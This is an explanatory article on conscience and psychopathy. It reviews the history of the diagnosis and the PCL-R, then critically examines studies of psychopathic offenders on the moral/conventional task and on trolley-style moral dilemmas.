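# Conscience, cognitive capacity and psychopathy: what the evidence shows about emotion and moral reasoning

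## Conscience, psychopathy and the two questions asked of them

Conscience is the capacity to judge one's own conduct by moral standards, to be moved by that judgment, and to feel guilty when one falls short. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and persistent antisocial conduct. Psychologists and philosophers study the two together because some people with psychopathy seem to know right from wrong but not to care. Researchers can study these people to learn which mental abilities remain when part of conscience is missing.

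Gary Gilmore, whom Utah executed for murder in 1977, is a familiar example of someone who could tell that killing was wrong and killed with little sign of unease. At his trial he asked to testify, hoping to argue insanity, because he had felt dissociated during the crime and thought he could not have acted otherwise. His lawyers replied that all four psychiatrists they had consulted thought he had known what he was doing and that it was wrong, according to Crime Library's *Gary Gilmore*. The University of New England's *Psychopathic Personality* (2021), a blog post that presents him as a classic psychopath, adds that he rarely felt guilt and did not learn from punishment. Neither is a clinical source. The psychiatrists were also answering a legal question about sanity, and a defendant can know that an act is wrong in the legal sense while understanding little of why. Gilmore was not without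 feeling either, since the same post describes his strong attachment to his girlfriend.

Cases like Gilmore's raise two questions. The first is what emotion and reasoning each contribute to moral judgment and to the motive to act on it. If Gilmore sincerely judged that killing was wrong but felt almost nothing, then perhaps people need emotion only to care about a moral judgment, not to make one. The second is whether conscience develops gradually as a mind becomes more capable, and what a mind needs besides intelligence to have one. An intelligent adult without a conscience would be evidence on both questions.

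### The parts of conscience

"Conscience" has several meanings. Dent (1998), in *Conscience*, lists a person's firmest moral convictions, the faculty for knowing moral truths, the examination of one's own desires and acts, and the guilt of a bad conscience. Korsgaard, in *Conscience*, starts with our awareness of the moral character of our own actions and the pangs that follow wrongdoing. She considers it more controversial to call conscience a source of moral knowledge or a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* describes similar functions and adds that they often overlap but are psychologically and conceptually distinct, which would allow researchers to test them separately.

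| Part of conscience | What a researcher can ask or watch for | What a person lacking only this part would do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the standards | Which acts does the person call wrong, and on what grounds? | Do wrong in good faith |
| Being moved by them | Does the verdict change what the person does when wrongdoing would pay? | Call the act wrong, do it, and perhaps regret it |
| Feeling guilt | Does the person feel bad after their own wrongdoing? | Admit the fault calmly |
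| Checking one's own conduct | Does the person compare their own acts with the standard unprompted? | Condemn in others what they do themselves |

None of these parts guarantees good behaviour. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it, because the people who raised him taught him that a slave is someone's property. Huck knows a standard, judges his conduct against it and feels bad about falling short. He still helps Jim because he cares about him. Conscience therefore differs from moral concern, which is care for the welfare of others for their own sake, and a test of one does not necessarily test the other.

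Philosophers disagree about how guilt relates to conscience. On one account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conscience consists of self-critical feeling. On a rival account, conscience is a kind of inner judge, and guilt is only an effect of its verdicts. If conscience consists of guilt, a person with psychopathy who cannot feel guilt has no conscience by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. But if guilt is an effect, that person might still have a conscience whose verdicts don't produce guilt. The philosopher Vujošević took a position close to this in 2015, arguing that people with psychopathy often hold normal moral beliefs but that the link from those beliefs to self-condemnation is broken.

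*Inside the Mind of a Psychopath* (Kiehl and Buckholtz, 2010) reports on a prisoner, called Brad, who seems to fit that description. He told his interviewer how he had abducted and raped a young woman and left her for dead. Then he said that the secret of a good relationship was caring, communication and compassion, and that he tried to practise them in all of his. He could state the standard but apparently did not apply it to what he had just described. Alternatively, he may have been trying to make a good impression. Deceit is part of psychopathy, so anything that a person with the condition tells a researcher about his own morals needs some discounting.

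### From "moral insanity" to the checklist

The idea of a person who knows better but does not act accordingly is much older than the modern diagnosis and is not only Western. The anthropologist Jane Murphy reported that people in northwest Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man whose mind knows what to do but who does not do it. Such a man repeatedly lies, cheats and steals, and reprimands make no difference.

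In 1801 the French physician Philippe Pinel described patients who reasoned normally but were overcome by fits of fury. A few physicians had already used the phrase "moral insanity" for the damage that madness does to the emotions or the moral sense when, in 1835, the English physician James Cowles Prichard made it the name of a separate disorder. This disorder affected the feelings, temper and habits but left the "knowing and reasoning faculties" more or less intact. "Moral" could mean "emotional" at that time, and Prichard's typical patient was an eccentric, so this was not clearly an early account of psychopathy. The historian F. A. Whitlock saw no resemblance between these early cases and the modern psychopath, although he thought that the diagnosis had slowly changed into something like the current one. Later physicians mainly kept Prichard's idea that feeling can be disordered while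 reason stays sound.

German psychiatrists introduced "psychopathic" as a technical term in the late nineteenth century and applied it to all sorts of people who did not fit in. The modern picture comes from *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. He described 15 cases in detail and proposed 16 criteria, which later researchers applied systematically to his own patients in *Cleckley's psychopaths*. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* summarizes his psychopath as having, among other traits, superficial charm, little anxiety or guilt, shallow emotions, no lasting intimate relationships and a failure to learn from punishment. Cleckley also separated psychopathy clearly from criminality, which *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* treats as a turning point in the history of the concept.

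The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare wanted a measure that different researchers could apply to the same person with the same result. He circulated a first checklist in 1980 and published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, in 1991. Hare drew on Cleckley's description but made two changes. He dropped the requirement that a psychopath be free of nervousness, and he expanded Cleckley's brief mention of antisocial behaviour into a set of items on juvenile delinquency, parasitic living, poor self-control and varied crime. A psychopath by Hare's measure usually has a criminal record, which Cleckley did not require.

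Nineteenth-century psychiatrists saw the crimes of the morally insane as symptoms of an illness, whereas modern psychiatrists tend to see a psychopath's crimes as an expression of his true character. *Remorse and Psychopathy at the Penalty Phase of the Capital Trial* (2007) shows American prosecutors using the modern view to argue for death sentences.

### How the PCL-R works

An assessor reads the person's file, usually interviews them, and rates 20 items. Each item scores 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if partly or possibly present and 2 if present, so totals run from 0 to 40. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* describes two broad factors among the items. One covers interpersonal and affective traits, including the callous and remorseless use of others, and the other covers an unstable and antisocial way of life. Researchers who have both a file and an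 interview commonly set the cut-off for psychopathy at 30. Those with only a file often use 25 because file-based ratings come out slightly low for people at the top of the scale, as *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* explains.

*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* opens with a 35-year-old violent offender in a secure hospital who had a very high PCL-R score of 38. He had assaulted and cheated on several partners and embezzled from an employer, took pride in manipulating people, and felt no remorse for any of it. North American prisoners average about 22, according to the PCL-R manual, and roughly a fifth score 30 or more. Statistical analyses of prisoners' scores have mostly found no natural break at 30 or anywhere else. "Psychopath" is therefore shorthand for someone high on a continuous scale, and two studies with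 different cut-offs may include rather different people.

Four of the 20 items concern emotion and responsibility: lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, callousness or lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. A person who scored 0 on these four and 2 on every other item would total 32, which is over the cut-off. Such a profile is rare because the traits tend to occur together. Still, a total score does not establish that someone lacks guilt, so a study that reports only totals is weak evidence about the effects of guilt.

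The claim that psychopaths lack remorse is also partly circular, because lack of remorse raises the score that assessors use to identify them. Evidence that high scorers feel less has to come from a separate measure. Larsen and colleagues (2025), in a review summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, doubt that such measures show much of a deficit in empathy. They add that clinicians find it hard to score remorse and empathy reliably.

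Psychopathy is not an official diagnosis. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM, used "sociopathic personality disturbance" in its first edition in 1952. Its 1980 edition introduced antisocial personality disorder, which is defined mainly by conduct that clinicians can agree about. Kiehl and Buckholtz estimate that only about one in five people with this disorder has psychopathy. "Sociopathy" is an older, looser term that the psychologist George Partridge promoted around 1930 to stress the failure to follow social norms. It is not a current diagnosis either. These labels are easily confused. Gilmore's psychiatrists diagnosed an antisocial personality disorder, and he died three years before Hare's first checklist existed, so others judged him a psychopath only later.

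Some critics would drop the concept of psychopathy altogether. Larsen, a philosopher in Toronto, argues in The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* that courts should stop using both the diagnosis and the checklist. The forensic psychologist Henry Richards replies in the same article that Larsen overlooks a lot of nuance and does not explain why a small number of people commit so many crimes. Heilskov (2026) remarks in *The Great American Disorder* that the concept has outlived its official standing by almost half a century. The questions about conscience do not depend wholly on how this dispute is resolved. Even if psychopathy turned out to be a loose bundle of traits, researchers could still ask what happens to moral judgment in people who feel unusually little guilt.

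### What a dissociation can prove

Much of the argument from psychopathy relies on dissociations, which are findings that one capacity is impaired while another is spared. The standard example, from memory research, is Henry Molaison. After surgery for epilepsy in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. His improvement showed that learning a movement does not depend on remembering the practice.

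The same logic applies to conscience. If moral judgment requires guilt, then anyone who cannot feel guilt should fail at moral judgment. A single solid case of someone who feels no guilt but judges normally would disprove the claim. In psychopathy, however, both the absence of guilt and the normal moral judgment are open to doubt.

"Spared" usually means that a study found no difference between two groups, but small studies and easy tests often miss real differences. "Impaired" rarely means absent, and a person with a fifth of the usual capacity for guilt might have enough for ordinary moral judgment. A normal answer can also come from an abnormal process. Brad could have picked up his maxims about compassion from a therapy group, and a test that only covers which acts are wrong would not distinguish him from someone who meant them.

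It also matters when in life a person lacks emotion. Perhaps a child needs to feel something at another's distress to learn what "wrong" means, but an adult can apply the lesson without feeling anything. If so, an adult who loses emotion through brain damage would still judge normally, while someone who lacked it from early childhood would not. Acquired sociopathy, the callous or antisocial conduct that sometimes begins after brain damage, is therefore a useful comparison.

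Even if people can make moral judgments without feeling guilt, guilt may still depend on moral judgment. It is hard to see how a person could feel guilty about an act without regarding it as somehow wrong. To show that each capacity is independent of the other, researchers would also need to find a second group that feels guilt but cannot make moral judgments.

### The theories at stake

These findings bear on the debate between *sentimentalism*, the view that moral judgment rests on emotion, and *rationalism*, the view that it rests on reason. Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant both described conscience as a sort of inner judge, but Smith's impartial spectator approves and disapproves with feeling, while Kant's inner court is practical reason applying the moral law. A sentimentalist would expect damaged emotion to damage moral judgment. A rationalist would look for the fault in reasoning, or would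 say that judgment is intact and something else has gone wrong.

The other pair concerns motivation. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. *Externalism* denies this and allows for what philosophers call an amoralist, someone who sincerely judges an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* raises the possibility that people with psychopathy can tell right from wrong but are too weakly motivated to act accordingly. Internalism is compatible with weak motivation, and internalists can also question whether the judgment was sincere. The two pairs are separate disputes, so a rationalist can be an internalist or an externalist.

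The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised the best-known scheme for measuring moral reasoning separately from conduct. He presented children and adults with dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. The scheme has three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people reason from punishment and their own advantage. At the conventional level, they appeal to the approval of others, their role, or law and order. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles by which they can criticise the law. The scheme covers only moral reasoning, so a person could in principle give a postconventional defence of property rights and still steal.

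### What "gradually" might mean

Kohlberg's levels suggest that morality develops step by step as thinking improves. But the claim that conscience emerges gradually can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

If conscience develops gradually, it may be a single capacity that grows steadily stronger, as a vocabulary does. A more capable mind should then have more conscience, other things being equal, which makes cognitively able adults with high psychopathy scores hard to explain. Alternatively, conscience may have several parts that develop one by one. A creature might then feel distress at another's pain well before it could state a rule, and might learn the rule long before it judged itself by it. In that case, the most useful answer to "does it have a conscience?" is a list of the parts present and missing. Psychopathy is easier to explain on this view, because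 some parts may fail to develop while others do.

Alternatively, nothing may count as conscience until some threshold is met. Korsgaard's definition suggests that this threshold could be awareness of the moral character of one's own actions. An animal that comforts its companions but never assesses its own behaviour would then have no conscience, though on the piecemeal view it would have an ingredient of one. The disagreement is partly about what "conscience" means, so further observation of the animal might not settle it. Even if there is a threshold, the underlying capacities could still develop gradually.

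Intelligence might matter on any of these readings without being enough. Kiehl and Buckholtz suspect that the social and cognitive skills behind conscience, like language, have an early period for development, after which they are much harder to learn. If so, an intelligent person could still have missed that period. They offer this as a guess and cite no study that tests it.

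## Tests of whether psychopathic offenders tell moral rules from conventions

Nearly every adult prisoner can say that assault is wrong, so asking only that tells a researcher little. In the moral/conventional task, the researcher also asks whether the act would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed it. An act counts as a moral transgression if people judge it wrong regardless of the rules, and as a conventional one if they judge it wrong only because a rule forbids it. Someone who thinks hitting people is wrong in the same way as parking on a double yellow line has learned what is prohibited, but seems to have missed the reason for some of the prohibitions.

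The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators developed the task in the 1970s. Turiel had studied under Kohlberg, who held that young children understand wrong acts only as those that get punished. Turiel doubted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children in his studies and later ones could tell moral violations from conventional ones by age four, so it would be surprising if adult men could not.

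### The questions and the scoring

A researcher reads out one story in which a child hits a classmate and another in which a child wears pajamas to class, then asks the same four questions about each.

| Question | Usual answer about hitting | Usual answer about pajamas |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do this? | No | Usually no, but more people say yes |
| How bad is it, from 1 to 10? | Very bad | Less bad |
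| Why is it bad? | It hurts the other child | The school has a rule, or it isn't the done thing |
| If the teacher said that anybody could do it, would it be all right? | No | Yes |

The question about the teacher's permission matters most. People rate moral transgressions as worse than conventional ones on average, but seriousness alone does not separate the two. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that pinching someone is probably less wrong than parking across the entrance to a freeway at rush hour, even though pinching hurts a victim.

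The British psychologist James Blair tested adult offenders with eight school stories, which Dolan and Fullam (2010) reused and listed in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks another child over, smashes the school piano or takes another child's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher.

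In Dolan and Fullam's version, each "no" to the question about permission earns one point, so a person scores between 0 and 4 on each set of stories. Someone who draws the distinction perfectly scores 4 on the moral stories and 0 on the conventional ones, a difference of 4. The difference is 0 both for someone who says every act would be fine with the teacher's permission and for someone who says none would be. Because these are opposite views of rules, a small difference is hard to interpret without knowing which view produced it.

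### Blair's hypothesis about distress

Blair started from ethologists' observation that in many social animals an attack stops when the loser signals submission. He proposed that people have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Blair, Marsh and colleagues write in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (2006) that a sad or frightened face increases bodily arousal, attracts attention and activates a threat response in the brainstem that usually makes the observer freeze. The observer doesn't need to know that any violence is occurring.

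This reaction could also teach a child moral rules. A child who hits another and sees him cry finds the crying unpleasant. After enough such episodes, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes the victim's distress as a kind of punishment that also teaches the child not to hit again. Wearing pajamas to class makes nobody cry, so the thought of it never becomes unpleasant in this way. Blair and colleagues later suggested that people learn conventions through anger instead. A pupil expects the teacher to be angry about talking in class, but once the teacher permits it, the pupil no longer expects anger and sees nothing wrong with talking.

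According to Blair, other people's distress never makes the thought of hurting someone unpleasant to a child with psychopathic traits, so the child has only the rules and the likely consequences to guide him. Blair therefore expects him to grow up treating hitting much like talking in class, as wrong only as long as somebody forbids it.

The hypothesis is about learning in childhood, so it leaves open whether adults still need emotion once they have learned the distinction. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, takes a similar view of emotion in general, arguing that normal moral development may require it but mature moral judgment may not.

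The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected in 2002 that Blair's mechanism could explain why people find something bad but not why they find it wrong. For example, people who see the distressed faces of earthquake victims think the earthquake is terrible, but they don't think it did anything wrong. Nichols also objected that Blair didn't explain how people think about conventions. Blair's answer included the suggestion about anger and a broader model in which the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, links acts to the distress they cause. Neither addition changes the main prediction about psychopathy.

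### The 1995 study and its odd result

Blair tested the prediction on 20 men in British high-security hospitals, ten of whom scored high enough on the PCL-R to be classed as psychopaths. The ten men with low scores distinguished moral rules from conventions in the usual way. The psychopathic men did not, and they were less likely to explain that an act was bad because it hurt someone.

Blair had expected this, but not the direction of the men's errors. The psychopathic men said that talking in class, like hitting, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, so on the face of it they took too many rules to be moral ones. Blair's hypothesis implied that they would instead judge both acceptable with the teacher's permission.

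Blair suspected that the psychopathic men were trying to look good. They were in custody and wanted to seem ready for release, so they had a reason to show respect for every rule they heard about. A man might have played safe by insisting on all the rules, whether or not he could tell that some, such as the rule against talking in class, were trivial. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood.

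The explanation also works only if the psychopathic men were keener to impress than the men with low scores, or worse at guessing what would impress a psychologist. The men with low scores were patients in the same sort of hospital and presumably wanted to leave as well, yet they did not condemn everything. Manipulation is part of psychopathy, so such a difference is plausible. Levy mentions a simpler reading, that the psychopathic men were sincere and regarded all norms as moral, though that would be a strange sort of moral blindness.

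Their silence about victims is harder to explain as strategy, because a prisoner who wants to look reformed has good reason to mention the person who got hurt. Perhaps victims came to mind less readily. This finding fits Blair's hypothesis better than any other in the 1995 study, but it depends on how researchers classified what a few men happened to say.

Twenty participants is a very small sample for such a general conclusion. By the usual statistical conventions, a comparison of two groups of ten has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology. Small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it, and two or three unusual men could have changed this study's result. Even so, Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, counted 1,830 citations of the study, and philosophers have used the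 supposed deficit to argue both for and against rationalism.

### The same stories with adolescents

Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's stories to 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. All of them had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour in young people. On a youth version of the psychopathy checklist, 39 scored low, 31 medium and 45 high. The interviewer did not know the boys' scores.

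When the boys judged the acts under ordinary school rules, the three groups distinguished moral rules from conventions equally well. When the teacher permitted the acts, the high scorers made the distinction less clearly than the medium scorers. Dolan and Fullam do not report the same difference between the high and low scorers, which is puzzling if psychopathic traits steadily weaken the distinction. They say their findings only partially replicate earlier work.

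The high scorers also tended to find both kinds of act more permissible, and conventional breaches less serious, than the low scorers did, which is the opposite of the pattern in Blair's men. This looks much more like the indifference to rules one might expect of a delinquent teenager. Boys in custody may care less about seeming reformed than men in a secure hospital do, or the strictness of Blair's ten psychopathic men may have been a chance result.

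In *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, a post on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers from another study report a broader range of abnormalities in the moral reasoning of juvenile offenders than in that of adults with psychopathic traits. They suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may just have become better at giving acceptable answers. Only the first explanation would mean that the adults had learned something about morality.

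### Removing the incentive to look good

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to decide which half, so that prisoners could not put every act in the moral category to show how much they respected rules.

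Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than that they can. With 109 prisoners, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. But if high scorers generally failed to tell moral from conventional acts, as Blair's men seemed to, the study would probably have found it, provided that the forced-choice version measures the same ability.

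Levy reports, however, that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet of the PCL-R did worse on the task. This facet consists of the four items on emotion and responsibility, which contribute at most 8 of the 40 points, so a real effect of shallow emotion might not show up in the total score.

Blair's hypothesis predicts this pattern. If a child must react to distress to learn moral rules, callousness should matter more than a varied criminal record. Aharoni and colleagues' findings are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that psychopaths in general have trouble telling moral rules from conventions than against the same claim about people who feel little for others. But the evidence for the narrower claim isn't strong, because testing several facets raises the chance of finding a relationship by luck.

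Intelligence also predicted performance. Levy says that it explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, which would mean a correlation of about 0.73. The exact figure needs some caution, because it is surprisingly high for a test about familiar kinds of wrongdoing and the summary of the study mentions IQ only as one predictor among others. Levy thinks that intelligent people can learn the pattern in how others use moral words, even if they don't share the concern behind it. If he is right, intelligence could partly make up for missing empathy on this task. Evidence for this would have to show that intelligence helps callous prisoners more than it helps other people, not just that intelligent participants do better in general.

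The same researchers published a follow-up in 2014 and again found no general failure to recognise moral transgressions among offenders with high total psychopathy scores. This makes the 2012 result less likely to be due to chance, but the follow-up is not an independent replication and does not resolve objections to the method.

### Whose view of wrongness?

A prisoner who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it may be reporting his own belief or what he knows other people believe. Blair asked the men for their own views. By Levy's account, Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what normal people would think, because their instructions presupposed a correct answer that participants had to find. A prisoner could sort acts correctly without thinking any of them wrong, just as an anthropologist can learn which acts a community believes the gods forbid without believing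 in the gods.

Levy also thinks that the instructions made the task easier. If a participant knows that five of the ten acts on a list are moral transgressions, he could pick the five that seem most serious and get nearly full marks without considering whether permission would make a difference, since the standard moral examples are mostly the more serious ones. And because he has to pick five, he cannot put all ten in the moral category, whether he wants to make a good impression or sincerely thinks they all belong there.

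These objections are good, but they do not restore Blair's conclusion. The psychopathic men in his 1995 study had a motive to hide their opinions, so that study did not reliably measure what they believed either. The forced-choice result at least makes it hard to maintain that high scorers are entirely unaware of the distinction. Levy proposes that many of them know which acts others regard as wrong but do not regard those acts as wrong themselves. He predicts that they would deny being bound by some moral rules if researchers asked the right questions and they had nothing to gain from making a good impression. Aharoni and colleagues' study did not test that prediction.

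### Whether the task measures a single moral capacity

Turiel's method relies on the assumption that moral transgressions are serious, wrong in other places and times, wrong whatever the authorities say, and wrong because they cause harm or injustice or violate rights. If transgressions often have some of these features without the others, asking people whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it cannot measure their moral understanding as a whole.

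Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues argued in 2007 that people's judgments of harmful acts can depend on custom and authority when the examples come from outside school. They asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a sailor as a punishment, either today or some 300 years ago, when whipping was common. They also asked about the physical abuse of soldiers in training, with or without approval from higher authorities. People were more willing to accept the harm when the custom of the time or the authorities permitted it. Many of them therefore judged a harmful act partly by whether it was allowed, somewhat as children judge wearing pajamas to class.

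The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral than Turiel's definition allows. A devout or very traditional man in 1995 might well have given the same answer as the psychopathic men in Blair's study, that a boy should not wear a skirt to school whatever the teacher says, and few people would have called his answer a symptom.

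Defenders of the distinction reply that Kelly and colleagues' participants may not have seen the whipping as unjust. If they thought that flogging was fair punishment at the time, or that harsh training would protect soldiers later, they were not saying that authority can make an unjust harm acceptable. Similarly, a punch in a boxing match hurts, but the boxers have agreed to it. The defenders claim that people think authority cannot make injustice or violations of rights acceptable, but don't think this about every act that hurts. Turiel's definition already included injustice and rights, so this claim was not added to save the theory. The reply means that researchers have to find out whether a participant thinks an act is unjust before they can interpret his answer.

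The philosopher Victor Kumar offers a different defence, arguing that the features of moral judgment usually but not always occur together, much as an illness can have typical symptoms that some patients lack. A few exceptions like the sailor would then be consistent with the distinction. Sackris is unpersuaded because he doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. He also notes that the task's history is circular, since Turiel took his criteria from moral philosophers, and philosophers later cited his results as evidence that the criteria were correct.

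The defence partly succeeds for the studies of offenders. Blair's stories are mostly simple cases in which ordinary people give the expected pattern of answers, so a group of British adults who did not would be unusual in some way. However, concluding that they lack a moral faculty would go well beyond that finding. Levy accepts that the task does not test morality as such, but still thinks it can show whether someone appreciates suffering as a reason against an act, which is close to what Blair wanted to know.

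### Understanding a rule and caring about it

If a prisoner with a high PCL-R score answers every question correctly, he at least knows how other people classify the acts. If his answers are honest, he also thinks that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. If he explains without prompting that hitting hurts the other child, he can identify the reason most people would give. Correct answers in the forced-choice version establish only that he knows how others classify the acts, and in Blair's version the other two conclusions depend on his honesty.

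A psychopathic offender who does not care about hurting a child could give the same answers as someone who hates the thought of it, so his answers would not reveal whether he cares. He loses nothing by rating hitting ten out of ten for badness, and the child in the story is imaginary. Levy compares such a person to the amoralist of philosophical tradition, who can use the word "wrong" accurately but as if in inverted commas.

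A poor score would not prove that a prisoner doesn't care about other people either. The traditional man who objects to the skirt may be devoted to his children and feel terrible whenever he hurts them. To find out whether the prisoner cares, a researcher would have to measure how he reacts to another person's distress, or what he is willing to give up to prevent it.

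## Moral dilemmas, reasoning scales and the pooled results

A prisoner can do well on the moral/conventional task by knowing what most people think about hitting. Moral dilemmas are harder to pass this way because people disagree about the answers. Psychologists who give dilemmas to people with psychopathic traits either record what participants say they would do or score the reasons they find convincing.

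### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can flip a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, you stand on a bridge above the track beside a large man, and you can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people accept flipping the switch more readily than pushing the man.

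Psychologists call these sacrificial dilemmas. They label the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", because utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. They label the refusal "deontological", after the view that some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good. Someone can give either answer without believing in either theory.

In 2001 the American psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues divided such dilemmas into *personal* ones, which involve direct physical harm, and *impersonal* ones, in which the harm is more remote. They proposed that the idea of pushing someone to his death causes a strong emotional aversion, while the idea of flipping a switch does not. They thought people who would push the man have to override this aversion by thinking about the number of lives saved.

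Someone with little aversion to hurting people has less to override, so if Greene's explanation is right, psychopathic people should be unusually willing to push the man, and their answers to the two dilemmas should differ less than usual. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain do give unusually utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, which made the prediction about psychopathy more plausible.

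### What offenders said they would do

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested this on 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and on 35 healthy men. Each man read 7 impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this?" The men had also taken a stress test, which significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men. This was some evidence, besides their PCL-R scores, that the psychopathic men's emotional reactions were weak.

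All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the psychopathic men did not differ significantly from the others on either. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotional reactions to judge dilemmas normally. They wrote that psychopaths know what is right or wrong but don't care.

The sample was too small to establish that the groups judge alike. With 14 psychopathic men, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopathic men said yes most often in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. That could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm. The published PCL-R scores are also odd. The paper gives the psychopathic group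 a mean of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6. The cut-off for this group was 26, and if every man scored between 26 and 40, the standard deviation could not be more than about 4.

The claim that psychopaths don't care has even less support, because the study did not measure whether the men cared about their answers. Cima and colleagues inferred that the psychopathic men didn't care from the contrast between their normal answers and their crimes. But the non-psychopathic offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences, and they gave normal answers too. Many people who are not psychopathic evidently fail to act on what they say about right and wrong.

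In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2011) used a stricter cut-off, comparing 24 men in a Wisconsin prison who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 24 who scored 20 or less. They also divided the psychopathic men by anxiety level, because some researchers think psychopathy has different causes in the two groups. On this view, it comes from an inborn lack of emotion in men with little anxiety, and is a by-product of other problems, including too much emotion, in anxious men. If they are right, only the low-anxious psychopathic men should be unusually willing to do personal harm.

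| Share of proposed acts accepted | Low-anxious psychopathic men (12) | High-anxious psychopathic men (12) | Non-psychopathic men (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal dilemmas | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| Personal dilemmas | 58% | 49% | 46% |
| Personal dilemmas about killing one person to save several | 74% | 63% | 61% |

Both psychopathic groups, low-anxious and high-anxious, accepted significantly more of the impersonal acts than the non-psychopathic men did, but only the low-anxious group accepted significantly more of the personal ones. Koenigs and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern. When the two psychopathic groups were compared directly, however, they did not differ significantly. A further test found a clearer difference between the least and most anxious thirds of the psychopathic men, but its published result is about what one would get by treating every answer as if it came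 from a different man. Each man gave ten answers, and a man who accepts one killing is more likely to accept another, so this test overstates the evidence for a difference.

The result for the impersonal dilemmas is more reliable, but it has little to do with weak emotional aversion. Some of these dilemmas involve breaking a rule for personal gain, such as lying on a tax return to save money. Koenigs and colleagues suppose that psychopathic men accept such acts because they are generally antisocial.

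Koenigs and colleagues think that Cima and colleagues very likely missed this difference because their cut-off was too low. In Wisconsin, ten further men with scores from 26 to 29 accepted 59% of the impersonal acts, the same as the non-psychopathic men. This explanation is sensible, but ten men are too few to make it very likely. The two studies hardly conflict on personal dilemmas. The Wisconsin psychopaths as a whole accepted 54% of the personal acts and the non-psychopathic men 46%, but the difference was not significant.

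Scoring callousness separately should make it easier to detect whether callous people are readier to sacrifice someone. In *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), Nicole Hauser and colleagues gave personal dilemmas to 60 male German offenders, half of whom scored at least 25 on the PCL-R. The men rated from 0 to 7 how acceptable the sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it. Total PCL-R scores were unrelated to either rating. Men with higher scores on the affective facet, which includes callousness, were less favourable to sacrificing one person, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

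The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. The correlations between the affective facet and the ratings ranged from −0.13 to −0.28, and most were not significant. The relationship became strong only when the researchers held the other facets constant, and such adjusted figures are unstable when the sample is small and the facets overlap this much. After some dilemmas, the researchers also showed the men a face and asked about the victim's sex or emotions. Perhaps some callous men realised that the researchers were interested in empathy and answered accordingly. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the most callous men found it easiest to sacrifice someone.

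### Accidents and threats

The trolley dilemmas may be a poor test of whether someone appreciates a victim's suffering, since anyone can count the deaths. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that direct tests of moral judgment had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths, and asked about harmful accidents instead. For example, a woman might put poison in her friend's coffee because she thinks it is sugar, and the friend dies. Many people feel that what she did was not entirely all right, even though she meant no harm.

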